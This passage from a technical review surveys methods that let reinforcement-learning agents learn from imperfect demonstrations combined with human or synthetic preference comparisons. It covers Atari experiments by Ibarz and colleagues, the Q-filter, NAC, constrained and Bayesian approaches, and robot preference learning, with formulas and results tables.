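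Some of the benefits of demonstrations are too large to explain this way. Agents trained on preferences alone made no progress in *Private Eye* or *Montezuma's Revenge*. In *Q\*bert*, agents trained on demonstrations and about 1,100 comparisons outperformed agents trained on 6,800 comparisons without demonstrations. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single episode, was enough for a significant improvement.

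How much demonstrations add also depends on the learning algorithm. Christiano and colleagues had trained agents on preferences alone with a different reinforcement learning algorithm, A3C. Their agent scored 13,000 in *Q\*bert* after 5,500 comparisons, almost as much as the later agent that also learned from demonstrations. In *Enduro* it scored 0, while the later preferences-only agent scored 1,600.

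Adding preferences to demonstrations helped more consistently. Agents trained on both beat agents trained by imitation alone in every game except *Private Eye*, and in six of the nine games they did so even with the fewest comparisons.

### Why demonstrations held the agent back in *Enduro*

*Enduro* awards points continuously, in proportion to the car's speed. The trained agents easily beat the demonstrator, who averaged 641 points and never scored more than 803. Doubling the number of comparisons from 3,400 to 6,800 raised the score from 1,400 to 1,600 for agents trained without demonstrations, but extra comparisons did not help agents trained with them.

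The demonstrations could have done this by distorting the reward model through the autolabels, or by keeping the agent from following a correct reward model. The evidence favours the second explanation. Ibarz and colleagues plotted the learned reward against the true score for agents trained with autolabels, and in *Enduro* the two matched well, especially over long stretches of play. The reward model often failed to distinguish clips that differed by a single point, but it had learned to penalise crashes, which was enough for an agent to drive well.

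That leaves the imitation loss, which was strong relative to the rewards. The researchers rescaled the learned rewards to a standard deviation of 0.05. In the earlier calculation with two routes, a weight of 1 makes the agent copy any mistake that loses less than 2 in reward, or 40 of those standard deviations. The effect was weaker in practice because demonstrations made up only about 4% of the stored experience in *Enduro* once the memory was full, although the algorithm replayed them more often than their share of the memory would suggest.

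A better reward signal seems to partly overcome this pull. DQfD, which used the same demonstrations and a similar imitation loss but trained on the true score at every step, reached 1,930 in *Enduro*. The comparison is loose, since the agents that learned from preferences received feedback on less than 1% of their experience.

Ibarz and colleagues also tested the imitation loss by gradually phasing it out during training. Scores rose in *Enduro*, as one would expect if the loss was holding the agent back, but fell in *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*. The researchers listed the idea among their unsuccessful ones and gave no scores for it, so the size of either effect is unknown.

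A plausible reason for the drop is that both games award points very rarely. An agent that drifts away from the demonstrated path gets little reward to guide it back, so it needs the imitation loss even after it has learned the path. In *Enduro*, the reward responds to every change in speed and can guide the agent without the demonstrations, so a fixed schedule for removing the imitation loss cannot suit both kinds of game.

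Two of the three NeurIPS reviewers of Ibarz and colleagues' paper questioned the decision to keep demonstrations permanently, because the demonstrations might be poor.

### Other weak demonstrators: *Pong* and *Breakout*

A weak demonstrator doesn't always hold the agent back. In *Pong*, the demonstrator lost by 8 points on average and never did better than a draw. The agent won by 19 out of a possible 21 points with or without these demonstrations. *Pong* needed very few synthetic comparisons in any set-up, so the reward was probably clear enough to outweigh the imitation loss.

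In *Breakout*, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. The best strategy is to dig a tunnel through one side so that the ball bounces around behind the wall and destroys many bricks. The demonstrator never did this. Ibarz and colleagues report that adding demonstrations made no significant difference, but adding autolabels as well lowered the score.

If this is right, the damage in *Breakout* came through the reward model, and phasing out the imitation loss would not have fixed it. Autolabels reward play that resembles the demonstrations, none of which shows a ball behind the wall. The reward model could therefore learn to assign high reward to the ordinary rallies in the demonstrations, although later comparisons of tunnelling clips would work against this.

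The evidence from *Breakout* is weaker than that from *Enduro* because the score in each run depends heavily on whether the agent discovers tunnelling. With preferences only, the average was 40 after 3,400 comparisons and 100 after 6,800, so the gap between 100 and 85 in the table looks small.

### When the preferences did the damage

In *Private Eye*, the demonstrations were good, and agents trained on both demonstrations and preferences did much worse than agents that only imitated, unless the researchers also used autolabels. The player is a detective who has to search a large area for a few clues, and even an agent with access to the true score has trouble beating imitation in this game.

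The synthetic labels were all correct, so labeling errors can't explain this. But most clips in *Private Eye* contain no points, and the program labeled two such clips as equal. The reward model could learn almost nothing about where the points are from thousands of these labels. The researchers also rescaled the model's output to the same spread in every game, so a model that had learned very little would still have produced rewards of the usual size. Those rewards may have led the agent away from the demonstrated path.

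Autolabels helped for the same reason. Each one marks one clip as preferred, and the preferred clips show the demonstrator on the way to the next clue. With autolabels, the agent scored 52,000, more than DQfD achieved with the true score (42,500) but well below the demonstrator's 72,415. Autolabels also improved scores in *Hero* and *Montezuma's Revenge*, where points are similarly hard to find.

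*Seaquest* shows that even an excellent demonstrator doesn't guarantee a benefit. The player controls a submarine, shoots enemies, rescues divers and must surface before the oxygen runs out. The demonstrator averaged 74,374 points, but agents trained with demonstrations and autolabels scored 500, while agents trained with preferences alone scored 1,000.

None of the agents learned to surface. Ibarz and colleagues had hidden the signals for losing a life and for the end of the game so that the agents could train on one continuous game, and had replaced the end-of-game signal with a small penalty. An agent that stayed underwater had more time to shoot, which made up for the penalty. The comparisons also didn't convey how valuable it is to bring a full load of divers to the surface, because a preference records which clip is better but not by how much. A clip worth 10 points gets the same label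 against a clip worth 11 as against one worth 100.

The learned reward in *Seaquest* thus appears to have ranked the demonstrated behaviour below staying underwater. This is a conflict as defined earlier, but here the demonstrator was right. DQfD trained on the true score reached 12,400, so a more accurate reward would have helped a great deal.

Reward models also became less reliable once the annotator stopped giving preferences. The researchers froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them from scratch. In *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, the new agents found behaviour that the frozen models rated highly but that lowered the true score. During normal training this problem didn't persist, because the annotator soon saw clips of the new behaviour and marked them as worse.

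### What changed with human annotators

Ibarz and colleagues repeated the experiment combining demonstrations and preferences, without autolabels, using human annotators. The annotators were contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning, and the researchers told them to judge only the outcome visible in each clip. In most games the agents did about as well as with synthetic labels, but they did better in *Beamrider* and clearly worse in *Breakout*, *Pong* and *Montezuma's Revenge*.

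Part of the reason was that the annotators mislabelled between 5% and 10% of the pairs. When the researchers added errors to the synthetic labels at different rates, rates of 5% to 10% had little effect in most games but seriously harmed performance in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Sparse rewards probably explain this too. If only one pair in twenty has a real winner and the annotator mislabels one pair in twenty, there are about as many wrong labels as informative ones.

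The reward model allowed for a 10% chance that an annotator answered at random, as Christiano and colleagues' model had. Half of random answers are right, so this amounts to an error rate of about 5%. The real annotators' error rate was up to twice as high. More importantly, some of their answers were wrong in a consistent direction, which an allowance for random errors can't correct.

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the annotators preferred clips in which the character stayed alive, although the game doesn't deduct points for dying. The agent learned to be passive. In *Pong* and *Breakout*, the annotators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The resulting reward sometimes made it worthwhile for the agent to miss the ball, because the restart gave it an easy hit.

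Annotators also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. They meant this as encouragement, but it produced what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the agent repeated the same fruitless movements. Demonstrations guided exploration more consistently.

Whether all of these answers were mistakes depends on the goal. Someone who penalises deaths might want a careful player, in which case the score is the wrong standard and the demonstrator's risky play is the problem. The experiment measures every agent by its score, so a high score is the goal by assumption.

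One of the NeurIPS reviewers worried that the synthetic labels passed the game's reward to the agent in another form. This concern affects how much we can learn from *Enduro*, where the preferences that conflicted with the demonstrations had no errors. It is somewhat reassuring that the reward model trained on human answers also matched the true score well in that game. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, however, human preferences were less reliable than the demonstrations.

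### Later tests with both signals

No published study seems to have repeated this experiment with deliberately weak demonstrators. Such a test would keep the games and comparisons the same and vary only the demonstrator's skill. Several later experiments resemble it in some respects.

Bıyık and colleagues used demonstrations to form an initial estimate of the reward and then refined it with comparisons. In their simulations, learning the reward from one demonstration and 10 comparisons worked as well as learning it from comparisons alone with 30 comparisons in a driving task, 35 in a lunar landing task, and 20 with a Fetch robot arm. The arm is much harder to control, so its demonstrations were worse. Adding more of them made the initial estimate more confident and less accurate, which could slow the later learning from preferences, though three demonstrations were still better than none.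 Because demonstration quality varied with the task, one can't separate its effect from that of the robot itself.

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) introduced T-REX, an algorithm that learns a reward from demonstrations ranked from worst to best. The paper compared T-REX with the published scores of the 2018 agents that used demonstrations, preferences and autolabels. T-REX received 12 demonstrations per game, all from partly trained agents and mostly far worse than the game tester's.

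| Game | Best demonstration, 2018 | Best demonstration, T-REX | Agent's score, 2018 | Agent's score, T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Beamrider* | 19,844 | 1,188 | 4,100 | 3,336 |
| *Breakout* | 79 | 33 | 85 | 221 |
| *Enduro* | 803 | 84 | 1,200 | 587 |
| *Hero* | 99,320 | 13,235 | 35,000 | 0 |
| *Pong* | 0 | −6 | 19 | −2 |
| *Q\*bert* | 99,450 | 800 | 14,000 | 32,346 |
| *Seaquest* | 101,120 | 600 | 500 | 747 |

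T-REX scored higher in three of the seven games despite its worse demonstrations, so the quality of the demonstrations doesn't determine the result on its own. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of quality, though, because almost everything else differed too. T-REX had no imitation loss, used a different reinforcement learning algorithm, and trained for a quarter as many frames. Its scores are also the best of three runs. Its lead in *Q\*bert* came from repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, a trick that no demonstration contained.

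*Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a team that reused the method of Ibarz and colleagues in *Minecraft*. The tasks, such as finding a cave or building a waterfall, had no score, and people judged the results. The team ran out of time to collect human preferences, so it relied on automatic labels alone. These ranked human clips above the agent's, the agent's above those of a random policy, and later clips above earlier ones.

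The reward model predicted these labels with over 80% accuracy in all four tasks, but training the agent on it brought no visible improvement. The team submitted its imitation-only agent and finished third out of ten. The high accuracy is weak evidence of a good reward model, because the pairs were so easy to tell apart that a model could label them by recognising human play without learning what makes it good.

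More recent studies mostly use good demonstrations. Brown and colleagues tested their algorithm, LEOPARD, on four simulated tasks, with 16 runs for each condition. The demonstrations came from agents trained on the true reward, and the failed ones were labeled as failures for the algorithm. Replacing half of the good demonstrations with preferences improved the agent's performance in HalfCheetah but worsened it in Lunar Lander and in Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. In the fourth task, a mixture that also included failed demonstrations worked best. The differences were noisy, and no task included poor demonstrations presented as good ones.

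*Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that demonstrations and preferences may conflict in AILP, an earlier algorithm that trains one reward model with both an imitation loss and a preference loss. AILP did worse than LEOPARD in all four of Brown and colleagues' tasks. But the demonstrations in those tasks were good, so a conflict like the one in *Enduro* probably doesn't explain the result.

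*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) varies the quality of both signals by adding random noise to the states and actions in demonstrations, and to the rewards that determine the simulated preferences. This noise can imitate a player's unsteady hand, but not a player's failure to think of tunnelling behind the wall. The reward model treats every demonstration as better than random behaviour, much as autolabels do.

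Real people's errors may differ from simulated ones in other ways. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, trained more than 500,000 agents on human and artificial demonstrations. They concluded that artificial demonstrations are a poor substitute for human ones, and that algorithms developed only on artificial data may perform badly on human demonstrations.

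## How can an agent use imperfect demonstrations and still surpass them?

Phasing out the imitation loss on a fixed schedule helped in *Enduro* but hurt performance in games with rare rewards. A fixed schedule also treats all demonstrations alike. *SCAPE* (2021), which trains a robot controller on suboptimal demonstrations, points out that lowering the weight of the imitation loss does not stop the agent from copying the undesirable parts of the demonstrations. Other methods use the agent's own experience or people's judgements to decide how much each demonstration should count.

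### Imitating only where the demonstrated action looks better

Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, trained a simulated robot arm with two networks. The actor is the policy and outputs one action π(s) for each state. The critic estimates Q(s, a), the future reward from taking action a in state s. Each update has three steps:

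1. The algorithm draws 1,024 steps from the agent's own experience and 128 from the demonstrations, and trains the critic on all of them.
2. For each demonstrated pair (s_i, a_i), it compares the critic's value for the demonstrated action with its value for the actor's action.
3. It adjusts the actor towards actions with higher values. Where the demonstrated action has the higher value, it also pulls the actor towards that action.

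The imitation loss is therefore

$$L_{\text{BC}} = \sum_i \lVert \pi(s_i) - a_i \rVert^2 \; \mathbb{1}\big[Q(s_i, a_i) > Q(s_i, \pi(s_i))\big].$$

The last factor, which Nair and colleagues call the Q-filter, is 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. They explain that without this filter, the loss prevents the actor from improving much beyond the demonstrations.

In the earlier example, the delivery robot copied the slow route once the weight λ exceeded 0.25. With a Q-filter, the weight stops mattering once the critic has learned that the slow route is worth 2.0 and the fast one 2.5. But if the robot has never driven the fast route and the critic estimates its value at 1.5, the filter leaves the imitation loss in place and the robot stays on the slow route. The method therefore needs a separate way to explore. Nair and colleagues' agent took a random action 10% of the time and added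 noise to its other actions.

The demonstrations came from a person in virtual reality, and some were very poor. In one task, the robot had to push a puck so that it stopped on a target beyond the robot's reach, and only 7 of the 100 demonstrations succeeded. The agent could still learn from the misses through hindsight experience replay (HER). HER stores each attempt a second time as if the place where the puck stopped had been the target, so a miss becomes a successful demonstration of a different shot.

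With demonstrations, the agent learned this task about twice as fast as with HER alone. It also learned to lift a block to a point in the air, which it never learned to do with HER alone, and it clearly outperformed a cloned policy. These comparisons test the whole method, so they don't show how much the filter contributed.

The filter depends on the critic's accuracy. *Learning Complicated Manipulation Skills via Deterministic Policy with Limited Demonstrations* (2023) compared a Q-filter with a gradually decreasing imitation weight, and the filter did worse in every test. The paper suggests this is because the critic misjudges actions early in training, which weakens the guidance just when the agent needs it, and because the filter switches the loss on and off abruptly. According to *SCAPE*, this switching can make the updates oscillate and keep the policy from settling. *SCAPE* adds that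 critics tend to overestimate values, which hides small differences in quality.

Random errors in the critic also pull the actor away from the demonstrated action, because training steers the actor towards whichever action has the highest estimate. If ten actions are equally good and their estimates have independent errors of the same size, the demonstrated action has the highest estimate only one time in ten. Even if it is better than the other nine by one standard deviation of the error, it has the highest estimate only about a third of the time.

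*A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort* (2023) adds a margin to the filter, so that the imitation loss disappears only when the actor's action looks significantly better than the demonstrator's. A wider margin makes a noisy critic less likely to filter out good demonstrations, but the agent also keeps imitating every mistake smaller than the margin.

### Dropping the imitation loss

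*Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2018) removes the imitation loss. Its algorithm, normalised actor-critic (NAC), treats demonstrations as experience with rewards. DQfD needs its large-margin loss to keep down the values of actions that the demonstrator never took. NAC's update rule has a similar effect.

The algorithm derives both the value of a state and the policy from Q:

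$$V(s) = \tau \log \sum_a \exp\big(Q(s,a)/\tau\big), \qquad \pi(a \mid s) = \exp\big((Q(s,a) - V(s))/\tau\big)$$

V(s) is a smoothed maximum of the action values, and the temperature τ sets how random the policy is. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, the algorithm forms a target Q̂ = r + γV(s′), where γ is a discount slightly below 1. It then changes the network's parameters θ in the direction

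$$\big(\hat{Q} - Q(s,a)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta Q(s,a) - \nabla_\theta V(s)\big).$$

A separate term keeps V(s) accurate. Standard soft Q-learning has no ∇V(s) in this expression, and that term is what pushes down the alternatives.

In the delivery robot example, both routes start with a value of 0, so with τ = 1 each has a probability of one half. A demonstration of the slow route then yields a return of 2.0. With a step size of 0.1, and ignoring the separate term, the slow route's value rises to 0.1 and the fast route's falls to −0.1. If the demonstration had ended in a crash worth −2.0, the slow route's value would have fallen and the fast route's would have risen. NAC therefore makes demonstrated actions more likely when they turn out better than expected and less likely when they turn out worse.

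Gao and colleagues first tested this on a small grid with two paths to a goal, using demonstrations of the longer path. After training on the demonstrations alone, both NAC and DQfD took the longer path because they had no data about the other. After further training in the grid itself, NAC switched to the shorter path but DQfD did not. Gao and colleagues attribute this to DQfD's imitation loss. Exploration may also have contributed, because DQfD rarely takes a random action, whereas NAC samples every action from a stochastic policy.

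#### The corruption test

Gao and colleagues then tested how much bad data each algorithm tolerates, using the racing game *Torcs*. The demonstrator was an agent trained by Q-learning. Five times a second, it chose one of nine combinations of steering and speed. On 30%, 50% or 80% of the steps, the researchers made it take the action with the lowest estimated value. They did this while the car was driving, so each bad action also affected the situations that followed.

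NAC did best in the test. The corrupted actions reduced cloning's performance most, but they also reduced DQfD's heavily. Gao and colleagues published the scores as learning curves without stating the values, and described the results at 50% and 80% as similar to those at 30%.

At 80% corruption, the worst action is also the most common one in the data, so a perfect clone would drive terribly. NAC can still learn from such data because the recordings include rewards. *Torcs* gives a reward at every step for speed along the lane and a penalty for damage, so a severe mistake affects the reward almost at once. The delivery robot's teacher makes a subtler mistake. All three recordings show a slow but successful drive, and their rewards don't show that a faster route exists, so NAC would at first choose the slow route and would need later exploration to find the faster one.

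The result was similar but less dramatic when the mistakes came from real people. Three non-experts each played *Torcs* for three hours. DQfD did better than NAC at first, but NAC soon overtook it.

NAC needs a reward for every recorded step, which a game supplies automatically but a person steering a robot usually does not. Its theoretical justification also requires correcting for the mismatch between the demonstrator's actions and the agent's own. Gao and colleagues left this correction out because it consistently made results worse, so the evidence for NAC's robustness is mainly experimental.

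NAC also stops using the demonstrations once the agent starts to practise. That suits a driving game with frequent rewards. But in *Montezuma's Revenge*, agents got worse when researchers phased out the imitation loss, so a NAC agent might well drift away from the demonstrated path there too.

### Keeping the agent near the demonstrator

Jing, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Soft Expert Guidance*, keep the demonstrations in use but turn the penalty for departing from them into a limit. Let R(π) be the expected return of a policy, and D(π, π_D) a measure of how much its visits to states and choices of actions differ from the demonstrator's. The two approaches are

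$$\text{penalty:}\;\; \max_\pi\; R(\pi) - \lambda D(\pi, \pi_D) \qquad\qquad \text{constraint:}\;\; \max_\pi\; R(\pi) \;\text{ subject to }\; D(\pi, \pi_D) \le d.$$

Suppose the delivery robot's best speed is 1.2 metres per second and its teacher drove at 0.8. The robot's loss is the squared difference between its speed and 1.2, plus a penalty of λ times the squared difference between its speed and 0.8. With λ = 1, it settles at 1.0, and any λ above zero keeps it below the best speed. If a constraint replaces the penalty and allows a difference of up to 0.5 from the teacher's speed, the robot reaches 1.2, because the demonstrations have no effect within that limit. If the constraint allows a difference of only 0.1, the robot reaches only 0.9.

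Choosing d is thus the main difficulty, and Jing and colleagues let it grow during training:

$$d_{k+1} = (1 + g)\, d_k$$

With g = 0.001, the tolerance doubles about every 700 updates. When the policy is so far from the demonstrator that no small update can bring it within the tolerance, the algorithm ignores the reward and only reduces the distance. Once the policy is within the tolerance, the algorithm updates the policy to increase the reward, using only small updates that keep it there.

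The experiments used six simulated control tasks with rare rewards, including one with a four-legged robot called Ant. The agent received a single recording from a partly trained policy.

| Method | Score in Ant |
|---|---|
| The demonstration itself | 1,942 |
| Imitation only | 968 |
| Imitation first, then reward only | −5,377 |
| Permanent penalty | −3,711 |
| Penalty with a decreasing weight | −117 |
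| Constraint with a growing tolerance | 2,646 |

The constrained agent beat its demonstrator by about a third, but the comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of constraints over penalties. In theory, an agent trained with a penalty should end up somewhere between the demonstrator and the best policy, yet the penalized agents did far worse than pure imitation. Unstable training explains such low scores better than too strong a pull towards the demonstrations does.

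In HalfCheetah, the researchers also tried fixed tolerances from one millionth to 1. A large tolerance made the demonstration useless as a guide, and a very small one lowered the final score. A growing tolerance generally did better than a fixed one.

Che, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Q-learning With Imperfect Expert Demonstrations*, object that this approach treats the demonstrator as being at a local optimum, where no small change in behaviour would increase the return. Real demonstrators rarely meet this condition. For example, a driver who hesitates at every junction would do better by hesitating slightly less. But Jing and colleagues' definition of an imperfect demonstrator already covers this driver, because it includes demonstrators who are at no local optimum as well as those at a poor one.

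Che and colleagues also argue that an agent that must stay close to the demonstrator can't deal with actions that are wrong, and this objection is harder to answer. Jing and colleagues show that some finite tolerance always includes the best policy, but this tolerance may be so large that the constraint rules out almost nothing. The fast and slow routes have few states in common, so a tolerance large enough to allow the fast route would also allow many useless ones. A growing tolerance will eventually allow the fast route, but by then the demonstrations provide little guidance on how to find it.

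### Trusting the demonstrator less as experience grows

Che and colleagues' own algorithm reduces the demonstrator's influence separately for each action, as the agent becomes surer of that action's value. They assume that the demonstrator chooses action a with a probability proportional to exp(β q\*(s, a)), where q\* is the true value under the best policy and β is the rationality coefficient. After each ordinary Q-learning update, the algorithm applies a correction:

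$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \beta\, W(s,a)\left[\mathbb{1}(a = a_D) - \frac{\exp(\beta Q(s,a))}{\sum_b \exp(\beta Q(s,b))}\right]$$

W(s, a) is the variance of the estimate, which measures its uncertainty. The correction raises the value of the demonstrated action a_D and lowers the values of the other actions. It is largest when the demonstrator's choice is unlikely under the current values.

With β = 1 and learned values of 2.0 for the slow route and 2.5 for the fast one, the teacher's modeled chance of choosing the slow route is 38%. If W is 1, one correction raises the slow route to 2.62 and lowers the fast one to 1.88, so the robot follows its teacher. If W is 0.1, the values become 2.06 and 2.44, and the robot takes the fast route. The robot switches to the fast route when W drops below about 0.4. Calculating W exactly takes too long in large problems, so the practical version estimates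 it from the number of times the agent has tried the action.

This replaces the Q-filter's yes-or-no comparison with a gradual one. Che and colleagues think the filter assesses demonstrations poorly because learned values are often unreliable and change frequently.

One test of the algorithm used a simple environment where the agent moves left or right for 50 steps. The demonstration always went all the way to the right, where the agent found either a treasure worth +1 or a bomb worth −1. With the treasure, the new algorithm and DQfD both reached the best possible reward after one training episode. With the bomb, DQfD failed badly. The new algorithm learned to avoid the bomb, although the misleading demonstration slowed it down.

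The next test used six Atari games and one human demonstration per game. The table gives average scores over three runs, with standard deviations. The DQN agent also received the demonstration, but it used ordinary Q-learning with no imitation term.

| Game | DQN | DQfD | Che and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Breakout* | 221 ± 75 | 291 ± 119 | 354 ± 132 |
| *Chopper Command* | 4,493 ± 1,295 | 7,067 ± 2,403 | 7,377 ± 2,801 |
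| *Freeway* | 30.4 ± 0.4 | 28.2 ± 0.8 | 29.8 ± 0.8 |
| *Ms. Pac-Man* | 3,628 ± 725 | 4,927 ± 993 | 3,550 ± 613 |
| *Seaquest* | 20,595 ± 8,248 | 22,388 ± 6,294 | 28,546 ± 11,613 |
| *Video Pinball* | 8,619 ± 12,582 | 17,235 ± 15,906 | 30,668 ± 18,772 |

The new algorithm has the highest average in four games, but most of these leads could be luck because there were only three runs and the scores varied so widely. The results also depend on the set-up. In *Video Pinball*, Hester and colleagues' agent without demonstrations scored over three times as much as the best agent here. *Freeway* comes closest to showing recovery from a weak demonstrator, since DQfD fell behind DQN there and the new algorithm made up most of the difference.

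The method's weak point is that it measures uncertainty by counting visits, which shows only how much data the agent has. The agent can have a lot of data and still be wrong about an action's value. Like other models that use a rationality coefficient, the model of the demonstrator can't represent systematic mistakes.

### Weighting each demonstration by confidence

An agent may have no reward at all to judge the demonstrations by. *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* considers a mixture of optimal and non-optimal demonstrations, such as one might collect through crowdsourcing, in which only some come with a confidence score. A score expresses how likely it is that the demonstration is a good one. In the simplest use of such scores, each recorded action gets a weight w_i in the cloning loss:

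$$L = -\sum_i w_i \log \pi(a_i \mid s_i)$$

If the delivery robot has three slow drives with a weight of 0.1 each and one fast drive with a weight of 0.9, the cloned policy takes the fast route 75% of the time (0.9 out of 1.2). With equal weights, it would do so 25% of the time. A second model can learn from the scored demonstrations to predict weights for the rest, so people don't have to judge every recording. Weighting also keeps whatever is useful in poor demonstrations, which would be lost if they were discarded before training.

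Weighting demonstrations can only shift the policy between recorded behaviours. If every demonstration shows the slow route, no weighting produces the fast one. The scores must also be accurate, and the model that predicts them may have no examples of good performance to learn from, as happened in *Imitating the Imperfect* when all the demonstrators were poor.

### Robots that improve on cloned policies

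Robotics researchers now often start from a large policy cloned from human operation and improve it with feedback on the robot's own attempts. Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, did this with π0.5, the general-purpose robot policy mentioned earlier. For the three longer tasks, they had between 100 and 148 demonstrations of varying quality. Their method, FPL, then works as follows:

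1. Annotators watch videos of two attempts and say which is better on each of several criteria, such as speed, hygiene or smoothness. In some tasks they name the criteria themselves.
2. A reward model learns to score any attempt on any criterion, using the Bradley-Terry model for each.
3. The policy trains on all the recorded attempts, good and bad, and receives each attempt's scores as part of its instructions.
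4. When the robot runs, the operator asks for high scores.
5. The researchers can add the new attempts to the data and repeat the process.

The policy's training loss is the usual cloning loss with the scores added to the input:

$$L = -\sum_t \log \pi\big(a_t \mid s_t,\; r_1(\xi), \ldots, r_K(\xi)\big)$$

Here r_k(ξ) is the score of the whole attempt ξ on criterion k. A clumsy demonstration teaches the policy what low-scoring behaviour looks like, so it can stay in the data. However, the operator has to request scores similar to those in the data, because the policy has learned nothing about scores far outside that range.

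Torne and colleagues ran each policy 20 times per task on a real robot arm. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Training | Set a table | Plate toast | Fold shorts | Cube into bowl | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 68 | 15 | 10 | 33 | 31 |
| Cloning plus the robot's successful attempts | 65 | 30 | 25 | 29 | 37 |
| One overall preference, same number of video pairs | 64 | 0 | 25 | 43 | 33 |
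| One overall preference, more video pairs | 77 | 10 | 30 | 19 | 34 |
| FPL | 94 | 70 | 55 | 81 | 75 |

FPL succeeded more than twice as often as cloning. This holds even without the cube task, in which the robot has to choose one of three bowls and would succeed a third of the time by guessing. On the remaining tasks, cloning averages 31% and FPL 73%.

A single overall preference hardly helped, even though those policies also received their scores as instructions. Torne and colleagues argue that annotators found the question ambiguous. For example, one attempt at the toast task might use the gripper's fingers, which is unhygienic, while another uses the spatula and drops the toast. The extra video pairs in the fourth row were meant to give the single-preference policy as many labels as FPL had, but it still had fewer in the shorts task.

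A simulated experiment shows how a policy can surpass every demonstration of its task. The robot had to put a nut on the right-hand peg quickly, but the only fast demonstrations were for the left-hand peg. FPL put the nut on the right-hand peg every time and took 27% less time than the cloned policy. It had learned speed from the left-hand demonstrations and the target from the right-hand ones. When the researchers added the robot's successful attempts to the cloning data instead, the success rate rose from 73% to 92%, but the robot took 17% longer. The demonstrations for the right-hand peg were slow, and an attempt counted as successful if the nut went on that peg, however long it took.

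Another approach gives each action an advantage label, which shows how much the action improved the expected outcome. In 2025, Physical Intelligence described a system that learns a value function from whether attempts succeed and how long they take, then gives the resulting label to the policy as an input. Torne and colleagues built their own version and tested it in a simulated task where the robot had to put two objects in the right containers in the right order without dropping them. It succeeded 17% of the time, compared with 4% for cloning, 73% to 79% for a single overall preference, and 84% for FPL. The data contained few complete successes, so the value function had little to learn from. Because this was a re-creation tested in a small simulation, the result is weak evidence of how well Physical Intelligence's own system works.

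Torne and colleagues tested learned confidence weights on the same task. They weighted the cloning loss by the average score from FPL's reward model, so that better attempts counted for more. This achieved an 18% success rate, compared with 84% for giving the policy the scores as an input, using the same kind of reward model. The gap could arise because weighting still mixes good and bad attempts into a single behaviour, or because averaging the criteria hides which part of an attempt went wrong.

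### When the reward that judges the demonstrations is learned

The experiments with the Q-filter, NAC, soft constraints and Bayesian corrections all used a reward that the researchers assumed was correct. Nair and colleagues' robot lost a point for each step when the object was more than 5 centimetres from its target. Che and colleagues used game scores. If a reward model trained on preferences replaces such a reward, its errors will affect which demonstrations the agent ignores.

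In *Enduro*, where the reward model matched the true score, a Q-filter would probably have stopped a mediocre driver's demonstrations from holding the agent back. In *Seaquest*, where the learned reward seems to have favoured staying underwater, the filter could have made the agent worse by removing the imitation loss in the states where the agent most needed it. NAC would have lowered the value of surfacing.

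Random errors in the reward mostly affect the agent's choice when two actions have similar values, so choosing the wrong one loses little reward. Consistent errors add up, because an action's value includes all the rewards that follow. With the discount of 0.98 that Nair and colleagues used, a reward model that overrates one kind of state by 0.1 per step adds 5 to the value of any action that keeps the agent there indefinitely. The demonstrated action would have to be better than that action by more than 5 to pass the filter.

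Bayesian weighting doesn't solve this problem either. As the agent gains experience, it becomes more certain of its value estimates and relies less on the demonstrator. But experience only makes it more certain of the rewards the reward model would assign. If the model is wrong about surfacing, the agent will confidently dismiss a correct demonstration.

Torne and colleagues' toast task offers some evidence of such harm. Cloning succeeded in 3 of 20 attempts (15%), while the two policies that used a reward learned from one overall preference succeeded in 0 and 2 of 20 (0% and 10%). With so few attempts, the difference may be due to chance. The error was more visible in the table-setting task, where the single-preference reward jumped near the end of an attempt although the robot had not just completed a major part of the job.

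These policies trained on every recording, so the reward model could mislabel a good demonstration but not discard it. A more direct test would run the same filter on the demonstrations twice, once with the true reward and once with a reward learned from preferences, and count the good demonstrations that only the learned reward rejects.

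## How can one reward model learn from both demonstrations and preferences?

If a reward model learns only from preferences, demonstrations cannot correct its errors, and a filter based on it may discard good demonstrations. Researchers have therefore trained reward models on both signals at once. The main difficulty is that a demonstration contains only the behaviour the person chose, without the worse alternative that a comparison includes, so each method has to specify what the demonstration was better than.

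### Multiplying the likelihoods

Jeon and colleagues' formula for demonstrations belongs to a framework called reward-rational choice, which treats every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options. A grounding function translates each option into a trajectory. For example, someone who switches off a robot chooses the trajectory in which it stops over the one in which it carries on. A comparison is a choice between two trajectories, and a demonstration is a choice among all the trajectories the person could have performed, Ξ. If the person makes each choice independently, the probability of all the feedback is the product

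$$P(\mathcal{D}, \mathcal{P} \mid r) = \prod_{\xi_D \in \mathcal{D}} \frac{\exp(\beta_D\, r(\xi_D))}{\sum_{\xi \in \Xi} \exp(\beta_D\, r(\xi))} \;\prod_{(A \succ B) \in \mathcal{P}} \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\beta_P (r(A) - r(B)))},$$

where 𝒟 is the set of demonstrations, 𝒫 the set of comparisons, and β_D and β_P are their rationality coefficients. The algorithm looks for the reward that makes this product as large as possible.

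The delivery robot's teacher drove the slow route three times and preferred the fast one in four comparisons. If these are the only routes and both coefficients are 1, the likelihood of all seven observations is σ(−d)³ σ(d)⁴, where σ is the logistic function and d is the fast route's reward minus the slow route's. The likelihood is largest when σ(d) = 4/7, which gives d ≈ 0.29.

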